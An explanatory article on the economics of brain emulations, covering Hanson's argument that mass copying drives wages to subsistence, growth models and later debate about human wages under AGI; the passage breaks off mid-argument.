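# Economies of brain emulations: mass copying, poverty and obsolescence

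## What a brain emulation is and what the scenarios assume

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Older texts call it an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson, who has written about the economics of the idea since 1994, calls it an "em". Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, but the idea interests economists and philosophers because an emulation would be a skilled worker that, as software, would cost very little to copy. If the hardware were cheap, emulations could do most paid work, come to outnumber biological humans (people living in ordinary bodies) and earn little more than the price of their own computers. Whether one expects earnings to be that low depends on which of the argument's premises one accepts.

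Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, trace the idea of brain emulation to a 1929 book by the scientist J. D. Bernal, who imagined artificial parts gradually taking over the work of the brain. Technical proposals came in the 1980s. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his book *Mind Children*, described replacing a conscious brain with software neuron by neuron, and in 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle worked out how electron microscopes and image-analysis programs might map every connection in a human brain, which he thought was "only a few decades away". Economic writing followed with Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy* about what copyable workers would do to wages and population. In May 2007 Merkle, Hanson and a group of neuroscientists and engineers met at a workshop in Oxford, which led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.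 The workshop kept to the engineering and deferred the social consequences. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed the field seventeen years after the roadmap, leaves them out too. The economic writing mostly takes a working emulation for granted and leaves out the engineering.

### From a brain to a program

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run programs written for an old one by reproducing the old machine's inner workings. A simulation only has to get the outward results right. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference formally. Take a system with an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that depends on the inputs I, and which produces outputs O through a function g:

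x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. No model of a brain is likely to meet this standard exactly, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny differences in the starting state grow. Under a weaker standard, the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

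Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but would fall short of an emulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. The same problem applies to skills, which matter more to an employer, because most of what a good surgeon or lawyer knows is never written down.

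The most likely way of making an emulation destroys the original brain. Technicians would preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and image every section with an electron microscope. Software would then line up the images and trace each neuron from section to section, and people would correct its mistakes. The participants in the Oxford workshop thought that the images would have to resolve details of about 5 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. Magnetic resonance imaging leaves the patient alive, but it cannot resolve details smaller than about 7,700 nanometres in living tissue because water in the tissue moves. The first candidates would therefore be people already dead, or people willing to have their brains destroyed. Hanson expects that some would be willing, and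 the economic arguments require only a few.

The resulting wiring diagram can't be run without a model of how each type of cell behaves. The simplest models treat a neuron as adding up its inputs and firing when they pass a threshold. Detailed ones track the flow of charged atoms through channels in the neuron's membrane. The synapses, which connect neurons, must also strengthen and weaken with use for the emulation to learn anything new. Researchers would set the numbers in these models using the images, chemical labels in the tissue and recordings of living brains. This is perhaps the least developed step today, because nobody can yet reliably infer how a neuron functions from its structure.

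Finally, a computer would repeatedly calculate the next state of every part from the current one, while a simulated or robotic body supplied sensory input and carried out movements. The emulation would need a body because people deprived of sensation start to think and perceive badly within days, and Hanson expects that an emulation cut off from the world would go mad. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, far less than emulating the brain itself.

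The computing power needed to emulate the brain itself depends on how finely one models it. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from whole mental modules to quantum physics. The estimates below, for one human brain running at normal speed, rise steeply with detail.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
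| 4 | Firing of single neurons, changing synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants placed the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Level 6 needs ten million times the computing power of level 4 (last column), so no one can say what an emulation would cost to run. The economic arguments tie wages to this cost without needing a figure for it, but they do assume it is low enough for emulations to undercut biological humans.

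Whole brain emulation also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is a level below which finer detail doesn't matter to behaviour. Someone emulating an old computer, for example, can track only the bits and ignore the electrons in its chips. They acknowledge that if brains have no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

### Copying without understanding

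This procedure doesn't require a theory of how people think. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without working out what the program does or why it works. For a brain, knowing the language means knowing how a small unit, such as a cell or a synapse, changes its state in response to its neighbours. If these local rules are right and the wiring matches the original, the model should have the person's memories, skills and temperament, even if nobody can say where in the model they are.

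Sandberg and Bostrom accept the basic point but add that researchers would need some understanding of function to decide which data matter and to test whether the emulation works. Hanson himself expects failures along the way, such as models that reproduce most of the brain correctly but get the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong.

It also leaves open whether an emulation would feel anything. The roadmap's criteria for success distinguish a model that can fill a person's role, "to perform all the tasks required for some normally human job", from one that has conscious experiences and from one that really continues the original person's life. An emulation only has to fill the role to compete in the labour market. Consciousness is relevant to the separate question of whether poverty or deletion would be bad for the emulation.

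### What makes an emulation an unusual worker

A copy is a new emulation started from another's saved state. It is identical to the original at first, and the two diverge as their experiences differ. All the copies descended from one scanned human make up a clan. Because emulations can be copied, a firm or a clan can pay for one long education and then make a thousand workers who all have it.

An archive copy is a saved emulation that is not running but could be restarted. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length study of an emulation society, Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations could afford to save one at least every five minutes of their own time. An emulation whose hardware burned down would then lose only a few minutes of memory. Archives might also help with a kind of ageing. Hanson suspects that minds would become rigid after a few centuries of experience, in which case an employer could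 go back to a version saved in its prime.

An emulation's running cost covers the hardware, energy, cooling and communication it needs to run at a given speed. Hanson argues that this cost is roughly proportional to speed over a very wide range, up to about a million times faster or slower than a biological human. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a biological human would live through a thousand days, nearly three years, in one calendar day, and its hardware bill for that day would be about a thousand times what it would be at human speed. Each hour of work it experiences therefore costs about the same at either speed. Running faster gets work done earlier, while running slower makes a small income last for more calendar time. The earliest emulations may have less choice of speed, since Sandberg and Bostrom expect them to run slower than the people they were copied from if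 computing power is the bottleneck.

Emulated workers could multiply very quickly, and this property has the largest consequences. A copy is ready to work at once, whereas a biological human first needs about two decades of care and schooling. The number of emulations could therefore grow as fast as factories could make hardware for them, if somebody paid. This is the main reason Hanson expects wages to fall.

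### The premises

The scenarios of Hanson and of later writers share a set of assumptions, and every conclusion drawn from them is conditional on these.

The scenarios first assume that emulations arrive before artificial intelligence can do all human work, so some jobs still require something like a human mind. In 1994 Hanson presented this only as an "if", but he thought it worth taking seriously because designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks there is. In *The Age of Em* he goes further and estimates that other forms of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. AI progress up to 2026 has made this timing assumption the hardest of the premises to defend.

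The scenarios also assume that people can alter emulated minds only slightly. Hanson allows a limited set of "tweaks" but no useful redesign. He can apply ordinary economics and psychology to emulations only because their motives remain recognisably human. This premise is linked to the first, because both assume that copying a brain is much easier than understanding it. If scientists understood brains well enough to redesign them, Sandberg and Bostrom observe, they could probably use the same knowledge to build an artificial intelligence.

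The remaining assumptions concern institutions. Markets are competitive, so employers hire cheaper workers when they can, and governments do little to restrict copying. Hanson chooses assumptions that seem most likely or are simple enough to reason with. He grants that strong worldwide coordination could hold down the number of copies, but argues that it would need intensive surveillance and that a ban in one country would only move the business to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom works from similar conditions in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, he considers a world where cheap substitutes for human labour are introduced rapidly, under low regulation and strong protection of property.

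The scenarios' conclusions depend on different premises. If the first premise is false, biological humans could still be poorly paid, since cheap AI would undercut them just as emulations would. But the emulations would not have jobs either, and Hanson's picture of a busy society of humanlike workers would be wrong. He says in the 1994 essay that the era of emulations ends once AI becomes competitive on cost or people learn to modify brains substantially. If copying were effectively limited, emulations would still have work, but they would not face the many competitors that push down their pay.

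### Subsistence, Malthusian, multipolar, singleton

A subsistence wage barely covers what a worker needs to survive and keep working. A farm labourer earns one if the pay buys enough food, clothing and shelter to last until the next harvest, with nothing left over. For an emulation, the subsistence wage is roughly the cost of running it. An emulation this poor need not experience hunger, pain or dirt, because a comfortable virtual room costs little, but it has nothing to spare if the rent on its hardware goes up.

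"Malthusian", after the English economist Thomas Malthus, describes a state in which population grows until typical income falls to subsistence. If a better plough doubles a valley's harvest, more children survive and the population grows, until after some generations each family eats about as little as before. The valley still produces twice as much, so a Malthusian economy can be rich in total and poor per head. Hanson points out that most humans before the industrial era lived this way, as have nearly all animals.

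The other two terms are about power. In a multipolar world, no single agent is in control; today's world of separate sovereign states is an example. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and exert effective control over such things as taxation and territory. A tyrant or an all-powerful machine would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic whose citizens disagree with one another. In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as limiting copying worldwide.

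## Hanson's contract lawyer: how copying drives wages down

In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that wages would fall, using the example of an emulated lawyer who drafts contracts. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether more people like her exist. If she agrees, she keeps her job, her spouse and her possessions, while the copy has her skills and memories but otherwise starts from scratch.

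Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree to be copied if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. That depends partly on the copy's income, which will be a lawyer's wage and perhaps interest on savings she gives it. If that income covers the minimum standard of living the copy needs, it would rather exist than not, and she has little reason to refuse on its behalf.

The copy also needs hardware before it can earn anything, but it can borrow the money. While wages are well above the minimum, a copy can begin life in debt, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. The lender might be the original lawyer or an outside investor, and Hanson suggests that the two sides might share the risk, as in a joint investment. To discourage default, lenders could refuse any emulation whose fellow copies had deliberately failed to repay, or lend to the whole family of copies at once,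 if the law allowed it. With loans available, the number of copies depends on whether the next copy can repay, and no longer on anyone's savings or generosity.

The lawyer may enjoy the company of copies and dislike competing with them. On balance, she will have some lowest expected income at which she would still make another. Above that income she keeps copying herself, and so do her copies, who have her skills and almost exactly her preferences. Each new lawyer lowers the wage a little, and copying stops when the wage reaches her minimum.

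The following figures are invented, as an illustration. Suppose that 1 million lawyers earn $100,000 a year each. Running an emulated lawyer costs $10,000 a year, half of it for hardware and half for energy and cooling, and the most willing emulations want another $2,000 for themselves. Copying then stops at a wage of $12,000. How many lawyers there are by then depends on the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent fall in the wage raises the number of lawyers hired by about 2 per cent. If the elasticity e stays constant, the number of lawyers N at a wage w is

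N = 1 million × (100,000 / w)^e

and the total wage bill, which starts at $100 billion, is N × w.

| Elasticity of demand | Lawyers at $12,000 | Total wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 million | $35 billion |
| 1 | 8.3 million | $100 billion |
| 2 | 69 million | $833 billion |

The wage is the same in every row because it depends only on what the most willing emulations will accept. Demand determines how many of them find work and whether lawyers as a group earn more or less than before. Those outcomes are harder to predict than the wage, because an elasticity estimated from today's small price changes would be a poor guide to a fall of 88 per cent.

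### Why a few willing people are enough

Hanson concedes that some emulations, perhaps most, would reject this reasoning and refuse to make copies. In an ordinary labour market, their refusal would help keep wages up, because a thousand people willing to work for very little are too few to lower the pay of a million lawyers. But a thousand willing emulations can copy themselves until there are 69 million, enough to fill every vacancy, so the others can't keep wages up by refusing. Hanson uses "a few" to mean enough willing emulations that they cannot effectively conspire to keep their pay high.

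Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs, even as the total number of lawyers rose. A large fraction of the new lawyers might be copies of a single person. The same would happen, more slowly, in trades where no emulation has experience, because investors can fund copies to learn a trade if its wage covers an emulation's minimum and the cost of learning the work.

Hanson lists several obstacles that would slow this down. Early emulations would have poor bodies or none, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. People learn most of a job by watching colleagues, and an emulation's first colleagues would be biological humans working at ordinary speed. A large group of near-identical emulations might also do badly at creative work. Most of these obstacles would fade as emulations and their equipment spread through the economy, but the workers would still be nearly identical.

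### Selection for people who can live on little

Hanson acknowledges that few of the people who would make productive emulations would accept a subsistence wage today. If their values didn't change, copying would stop early, at what he calls a values limit, when almost no capable emulation thought another copy was worth making at the going wage. The subsistence limit is lower. At that point, cutting the standard of living further would reduce a worker's output so much that the worker couldn't afford even the reduced standard.

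He expects wages to fall past the values limit because copying makes the values of people who accept low wages more common. In the invented example, with an elasticity of 2, suppose one lawyer will make copies only while the wage is above $30,000, and another will continue down to $12,000. At $30,000 there is work for about 11 million lawyers. As the wage falls to $12,000, that number grows to 69 million. All of the growth comes from the second lawyer, whose copies make up at least 58 million of the total. The typical lawyer is now someone who values life even when it is hard, although no individual has changed their mind.

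Ability matters as well as willingness. Hanson measures wages per unit of work produced, so an emulation who drafts two contracts an hour for $10 outcompetes one who drafts a single contract an hour for $6. The people copied most are therefore those who ask for the least money relative to what they produce.

The same kind of selection acts slowly on biological humans. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. A small minority like this could in principle dominate the population, but that would take many generations, and the economy and culture change faster. Children also pick up values from people other than their parents, whereas an emulation's copy starts with all of its parent's values. A new generation of emulations takes only as long as the hardware takes to build.

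Investors would speed things up further by seeking out the few capable people with the "most extreme and pliable values", because they want borrowers who will repay. Hanson adds that someone might try to alter emulations with the equivalent of drugs, or with torture, restarting from the same saved state until something worked. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

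Hanson thinks that in the long run selection favours whatever gives a line of copies the best financial return. Emulations who are reluctant to copy themselves lose ground, and those who copy themselves wildly because they like having copies eventually lose ground too, as their wealth runs down. Leisure and comfort survive if they make workers more productive, but "frills" disappear, so he doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible.

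Hanson's lawyer is willing to make copies and cares whether they will think their lives worth living, but someone could have the first trait without the second. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a later instalment of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, observes that egoists who don't identify with their copies might consent to copying with almost no assurances about how the copies would live. Such people would push wages down as effectively as Hanson's lawyer, but their copies might not be content with the result. Low wages alone are therefore weak evidence that the workers accept their lives.

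### The later wage formula

Hanson later described the floor under wages more exactly. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from the time when he was writing *The Age of Em*, he divided the wage for any type of job into three parts:

wage = running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete

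The middle term is small for any common job. If a hundred copies share an education that costs $300,000, each must earn back $3,000 over its career, but with a million copies that falls to 30 cents. Long training would noticeably raise wages only in rare specialisms.

The last term plays the same role as the lawyer's threshold. In the 1994 version, each copy is free to make further copies, so one willing lawyer can drive the wage down to her own minimum as her copies undercut one another. Hanson now expects clans to bargain as units. A clan with no rival could hold out for much more than its costs, so the wage approaches cost only once a second clan can do the job about as well and is willing to take it. In the invented example, running costs are $10,000, training costs almost nothing per copy, and $2,000 is enough to bring in the second clan.

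If this is right, most of today's rewards for talent would disappear too. In a review of *The Age of Em* for the economics site Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's argument that the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any others, so employers need not pay extra for intelligence or health. Employers would also hire a different mix of workers. If firms now employ fewer lawyers relative to janitors because lawyers cost more, they would employ relatively more lawyers once both cost about the same.

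In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that by the time 1,000 humans have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. Each type of job needs at least two candidates who are good at it and cheap, and more scans and tweaks make such candidates easier to find. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, Hanson thinks a few hundred to a thousand brains would provide enough variation because they would come from the most productive people on the planet.

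If running an emulation costs $10,000, a factor of four would allow wages of up to about $40,000. An emulation earning $40,000 could lose half its income and keep running, while one earning $12,000 would face eviction (removal from its hardware for lack of money) after a much smaller loss. The estimate is also a judgement about how much people vary, which nobody has been able to test. No one knows how low a wage the world's best lawyers or engineers would accept for copies of themselves, and their survey answers might differ from what they would do if an investor made an offer.

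### If emulations refuse to copy themselves

Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting on a debate between Caplan and Hanson in Econlib (2016), objected that Malthus's argument relied on a strong urge to have children, and that emulations might have no comparable urge to make copies. He observed that birth control has already broken the link between sex and population growth, and asked why emulations would want as many emulations as possible to exist. He argued that nobody would build hardware just to run free software.

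The lawyer's case partly answers Woolsey, because she doesn't want more lawyers. The pressure to add them comes from whoever profits by hiring or funding one. As long as a lawyer's work is worth more than the lawyer costs, somebody gains by adding another, and the growth stops when the gain is gone. Woolsey's own rule is that people build hardware for a purpose and then create as much software as the purpose requires. If the purpose is paid work and the software is a worker, his rule leads to the same result.

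Widespread refusal is a more serious problem for the argument, and how serious depends on how rare willing people are. If one suitable person in a hundred would accept very low pay for their copies, a thousand random scans would include about ten such people. If only one in ten thousand would accept, the scans would probably include none. However, investors wouldn't choose at random, and Hanson's account of selection assumes that they would look for willing people.

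A refusal also holds only if the emulation controls its own file. In 1994 Hanson warned that an emulation who lost one copy to thieves might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves, and in the io9 interview he expects some emulations to let anyone copy them for free. He doesn't predict that most would be slaves. He argues that an owner gains little by owning a worker when wages are near subsistence, since a free one costs about the same. Caplan replied in the Econlib debate that terror motivates people who cannot quit, even in complex work, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists. However employers treated them, forced copies would add to the supply of labour in the same way as voluntary ones.

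### If clans collude

In the passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson says his prediction assumes that emulations have not organised to avoid competing. They would have good reason to organise. In the invented example with an elasticity of 2, a single clan controlling all emulated lawyers would gain most by charging $24,000, twice the lowest wage it would accept. It would supply about 17 million lawyers and receive about $208 billion a year more than the minimum it would accept for them. With an elasticity of 0.5 the motive is even stronger, because competition cuts the profession's total pay from $100 billion to $35 billion.

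Such an agreement would be fragile. If two equally good clans share the market at $24,000, either can offer lawyers at $23,000 and take nearly all of it, because it can make extra workers as fast as it can get hardware. Members of a human trade union are also tempted to undercut each other, but no single member can do everyone else's job. An agreement might last among two or three capable clans, since each could watch the others closely, but it probably would not last among dozens, so the outcome depends heavily on how many people are scanned.

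Collusion inside a clan is easier, and Hanson regards it as necessary. A clan has to pay for training and for finding customers, and it would never recover that money if any copy could sell its labour for only its running cost. In his 1994 essay, he suggested that some families of copies would decide centrally how many to make, much as a software company charges more than the cost of one more download. He later concluded that clans unable to coordinate would go bankrupt.

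A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias doubted that clan discipline could last. If computing time always went to the highest bidder, the commenter argued, any emulation facing deletion would offer all its earnings to stay alive, whatever it had promised its clan. A single defector who allowed copies of itself could wipe out the clan's margin. Wages would then equal the cost of hardware, instead of about twice that cost, the figure the commenter took from Hanson's book. Hanson answered that contracts would bind the copies. A clan pays for training in return for a share of wages, so a copy may not accept a job that pays too little to cover that share, and clans without such contracts disappear.

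His answer explains why a clan would want the contract and why clans that could enforce it would outlast the rest, but not how they would enforce it against a copy who expects to die by obeying. Courts could help by punishing anyone who hosted a runaway, but Hanson expected illicit copying to be a big problem. Both sides agree that competition would eliminate any large surplus. They disagree about whether a small one would survive, which would matter a lot to an emulation trying to save for a bad year.

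### If the best workers are scarce

Copying a talented worker doesn't make other workers equally talented, so a clan that is better at a job than every other can charge for the difference. Hanson estimates this difference in Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the revised edition of *The Age of Em*. Among 10 billion people whose ability follows a normal distribution, the best is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the second best is only about 0.15 below that. Using the spread of today's wages to convert this into productivity, he estimates that the best person in the world at a task would be four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3 per cent more productive than the runner-up.

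Employers can hire any number of copies from either the best clan or the runner-up, so they compare the two. In the lawyer example, a 3 per cent edge over a rival earning $12,000 is worth about $360 a year. Hanson expresses this edge as leisure, saying that on a 70-hour week the best clan could take about 20 extra minutes off a day and still match its closest rival.

Hanson thinks the true figure is higher. Real abilities probably include more extreme cases than the bell curve allows. The richest people today are each about 10 per cent richer than the next, and a gap that size in emulations' incomes would buy roughly an hour a day of extra leisure. Collusion would also help. If the top two clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the first could take 30 extra minutes instead of 20, and the second 10 instead of none. Overall, he estimates two to six minutes of extra leisure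 per hour of work. In the discussion below the post, he accepts that the clan might spend the money on something other than its workers' free time.

Scarce talent therefore raises wages by a few per cent, or perhaps 10, if the workers are all recognisably human and the runner-up is nearly as good. Billy Brown questioned the first condition in a mailing-list post, *Uploaded memories* (Brown 1999), after Hanson had written that he saw "very little chance" of typical copies escaping near-subsistence incomes and asked for contrary scenarios. Brown suggested that some minds might run one job or thousands at once, depending on their design, and that those who upgraded themselves aggressively could grow richer while cheap humanlike copies kept only certain fields. Hanson excludes this by assuming that nobody can usefully redesign an emulated mind. Without that assumption, a few upgraded minds might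 escape poverty, but the ordinary copies competing with them would be no better paid.

### If governments limit copying

This argument assumes that anyone who can pay for a copy may make one. A legal cap on the number of copies, or a minimum wage, would stop wages from falling to the lowest level that willing workers would accept. Hanson agrees that minimum wages could raise pay, but adds in the io9 interview that the incentive to cheat would grow with the gap between the legal wage and the market wage. In the lawyer example, a minimum of $50,000 would let an employer save $38,000 a year on every hidden copy. In his 1994 essay, Hanson also expects people to use cryptography to hide copying, even under a world government.

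By 2012 Hanson was calling falling wages in a world of copyable workers "a very robust prediction that only very draconian intervention globally could stop". He was speaking of robots in general, including emulations, in a conference talk on the future of AI, later published as a transcript (Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*). Caplan, who dismisses much of *The Age of Em*, had already agreed in a 2011 Econlib post that cheap, near-perfect substitutes for human labour would bring the wages of both humans and machines down to subsistence, although people with other income could live far above it.

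How draconian enforcement would have to be depends on how big a computer a hidden copy needs, which nobody yet knows. If the computer fitted under a desk, inspectors would have to search private homes and offices. If it filled a warehouse and needed its own power supply, a government could find most illegal copies from electricity bills and chip sales, and Hanson's warning about evasion would be much weaker.

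## Hanson's growth model: rising output, falling wages and the humans who own capital

The contract lawyer's case covers one profession. In a whole economy, cheap workers in one trade make work in other trades more valuable, and their output can pay for building more workers. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, written a few years after his 1994 essay, Hanson put these effects into a standard growth model. The model applies to any machine that can do a human's job, and Hanson mentions emulations as one way to get such a machine.

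### Machines that help workers and machines that replace them

The model starts with an equation for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is the economy's yearly output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents show how strongly each input affects output. If α is 0.25, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent. Hanson assumes that the three exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling all three inputs less than doubles output.

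There are two kinds of worker, so L = H + U, where H is biological humans and U is machines intelligent enough to take a human's place. Machine workers and ordinary computers both cost P per unit, and P falls steadily. People either consume the output (C) or turn it into new capital:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

Primes denote yearly increases. In a competitive market, a worker earns the output that one more worker would add, which in this model is αY/L.

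As long as computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, so U is zero. The wage is then αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person, and better computers raise wages along with output. Hanson compares this to transport, where carriages first made horses more useful and cars later replaced them.

Once P has fallen far enough, a machine worker earns as much as an ordinary computer of the same price, and investors start building both. They keep adding machine workers until the wage equals the cost of hiring a computer for a year:

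wage = (interest rate + yearly rate of fall in computer prices) × P

Falling prices count as a cost because this year's computer will be worth less next year. Every worker, human or machine, now earns this wage. For an emulation it is the subsistence wage, apart from energy and other costs that the model leaves out. The emulation's wage falls every year, but so does the rent on its hardware, so it doesn't get steadily poorer. A biological human living on the same wage does get steadily poorer, unless food and housing get cheaper as fast as computers.

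Hanson then chooses numbers he considers conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology improving by 1 per cent a year, the human population growing by 1.5 per cent and computer prices halving every two years. If a, h and p stand for these three rates (p is about 34.7 per cent, compounded continuously), steady growth is

before machine workers: (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ) = (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48 ≈ 4.3 per cent a year

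after: (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ) = (1 + 9.36) / 0.23 ≈ 45 per cent a year

In Hanson's model, output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Over six years, output would grow about 16-fold and the wage would fall to an eighth of its starting level, which implies about 128 times as many workers.

The acceleration depends heavily on falling computer prices. The model's economy grows ten times faster because labour starts to improve as quickly as computer hardware. If hardware stopped improving, p would be zero in the second formula, growth would return to 1/0.23, or about 4.3 per cent, and wages would stop falling.

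In one variation of Hanson's model, the human advantage over machines varies by job, and machines take over the jobs where it is smallest. Wages rise while people still do most jobs and fall later, provided there is a limit to how much better than machines people are at the hardest ones. On one set of assumptions, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in just four years.

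In another variation, technology improves as producers gain experience. Cutting the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating and never reaches a steady rate. Nobody can measure the importance of human labour that precisely, so this version is nearly useless for forecasting, and Hanson bases his estimates on the less sensitive one.

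### Why growth speeds up when factories can make workers

In a 2015 article for Angle Journal, Hanson attributes the acceleration to the removal of a bottleneck. Foragers could easily have more children but struggled to find new sources of food. Farmers ran short of good land. Industrial economies have plenty of land and can build machines quickly, but they can't quickly produce skilled workers. A firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than twice the output. If factories can make emulations as fast as they make machines, the firm can double its workers too. Hanson thinks emulations would have enormous room to grow before raw materials and land eventually ran out.

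The bottleneck shows up in the denominators of the two growth formulas. Before machine workers, an extra percentage point of technological progress adds about two points to growth. Afterwards it adds more than four, because people can invest the extra output in machine workers as well as equipment. Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, describes the same feedback, in which more capital produces more output and that output pays for more capital.

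How far this feedback goes depends on returns to scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth rest on a "knife-edge" assumption. Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to some power. If the power is exactly 1, growth can continue at a steady rate. If it is slightly below 1, growth from accumulation alone eventually fades, and if it is above 1, output heads for infinity. This is a serious problem for Hanson's learning-by-doing variation. The objection applies less to his main model, because the exponents on everything that investors can add sum to only 0.77. That model relies instead on hardware getting cheaper, which could also stop.

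### Could an economy double in a month?

By 2015 Hanson was suggesting a doubling time shorter than 18 months. He writes in Angle Journal that an emulation economy might double in a month, a week or even less, and he gives a physical and a historical reason.

The physical argument is that if factories make both the equipment and the workers who run it, the economy can double about as fast as the factories can build a second set of everything. A machine shop might quickly produce its own weight in tools, but it also needs mines, power stations and chip plants, so the economy can double only as fast as the slowest essential part can be duplicated. If tools could double in a month and power stations in a year, most of the new tools would soon have no electricity.

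Matthew Barnett writes in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that doubling the American railway network would take years of planning and permits, and that even the world's supply of computing power takes a few years to double. Fast emulations could speed up the planning, but concrete would still need time to set. Hanson's growth model assumes that new capital is ready instantly, so it can't be used to estimate how long building would take.

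The historical argument comes from *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998), which fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years and finds three eras, each with its own steady growth rate. The doubling times below are the rounded ones Hanson gives in Angle Journal.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
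| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |

If a new era sped up growth by a factor of 67 to 250, output would double every three weeks to three months. In his 1998 abstract, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

Two past speed-ups are very few to extrapolate from, and the data behind them are poor. David Roodman, in an analysis of long-run growth for Coefficient Giving, notes that Hanson relied mainly on figures from the economist Brad De Long, and asks how anyone could know what the world produced in 5000 BCE. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, observes that growth may have accelerated continuously rather than in distinct eras, in which case there is no pattern of sudden jumps to extend. Even if a new era comes, the pattern is no reason to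 think emulations will cause it.

In the growth paper, Hanson used this method to reach a median prediction that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. 2025 passed without any such change, but Hanson had stressed the large uncertainty, and a missed median doesn't refute the method.

It is also unclear what a monthly doubling would mean if the goods were changing. Trammell (2025) points out in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that new goods can slow measured growth even after full automation. It seems reasonable to expect cheap emulations to raise growth well above today's rate, but a doubling time of a month is closer to a guess.

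### Must human wages fall?

Hanson expects emulations to take over the economy quickly once hiring one costs much less than a biological human needs to live on. Most biological humans would then have to retire. Economists have since studied the same transition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every human job. Much of their work also applies to emulations, since the models require only that factories can produce workers.

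Barnett argues that human wages will probably fall below subsistence eventually. In the short run, AGI workers might multiply faster than the buildings and machines they need, so each worker would have less to work with. Better technology could offset this for years, but it can't improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy become the limits, and each additional worker adds less.

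When wages fell below subsistence in the past, workers starved, labour became scarce and wages recovered. Barnett points out that this recovery can't protect biological humans if machine workers survive on less than they do. He also addresses comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by trading even when one is better at everything. The principle implies that biological humans could still find useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay would cover food. His personal guess, which is not an output of his model, is that the chance of wages below human subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

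The economist Philip Trammell is less sure that wages would fall. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2025, he shows that the effect depends on returns to scale and on how closely machines can replace people. If they are perfect substitutes, some fixed number of machines can always replace one worker. If they are imperfect substitutes, the economy could run without people, but people still add something that becomes more valuable as machines multiply. With one type of labour, one type of capital and no change in the technology that makes labour itself more productive, human wages change as follows.

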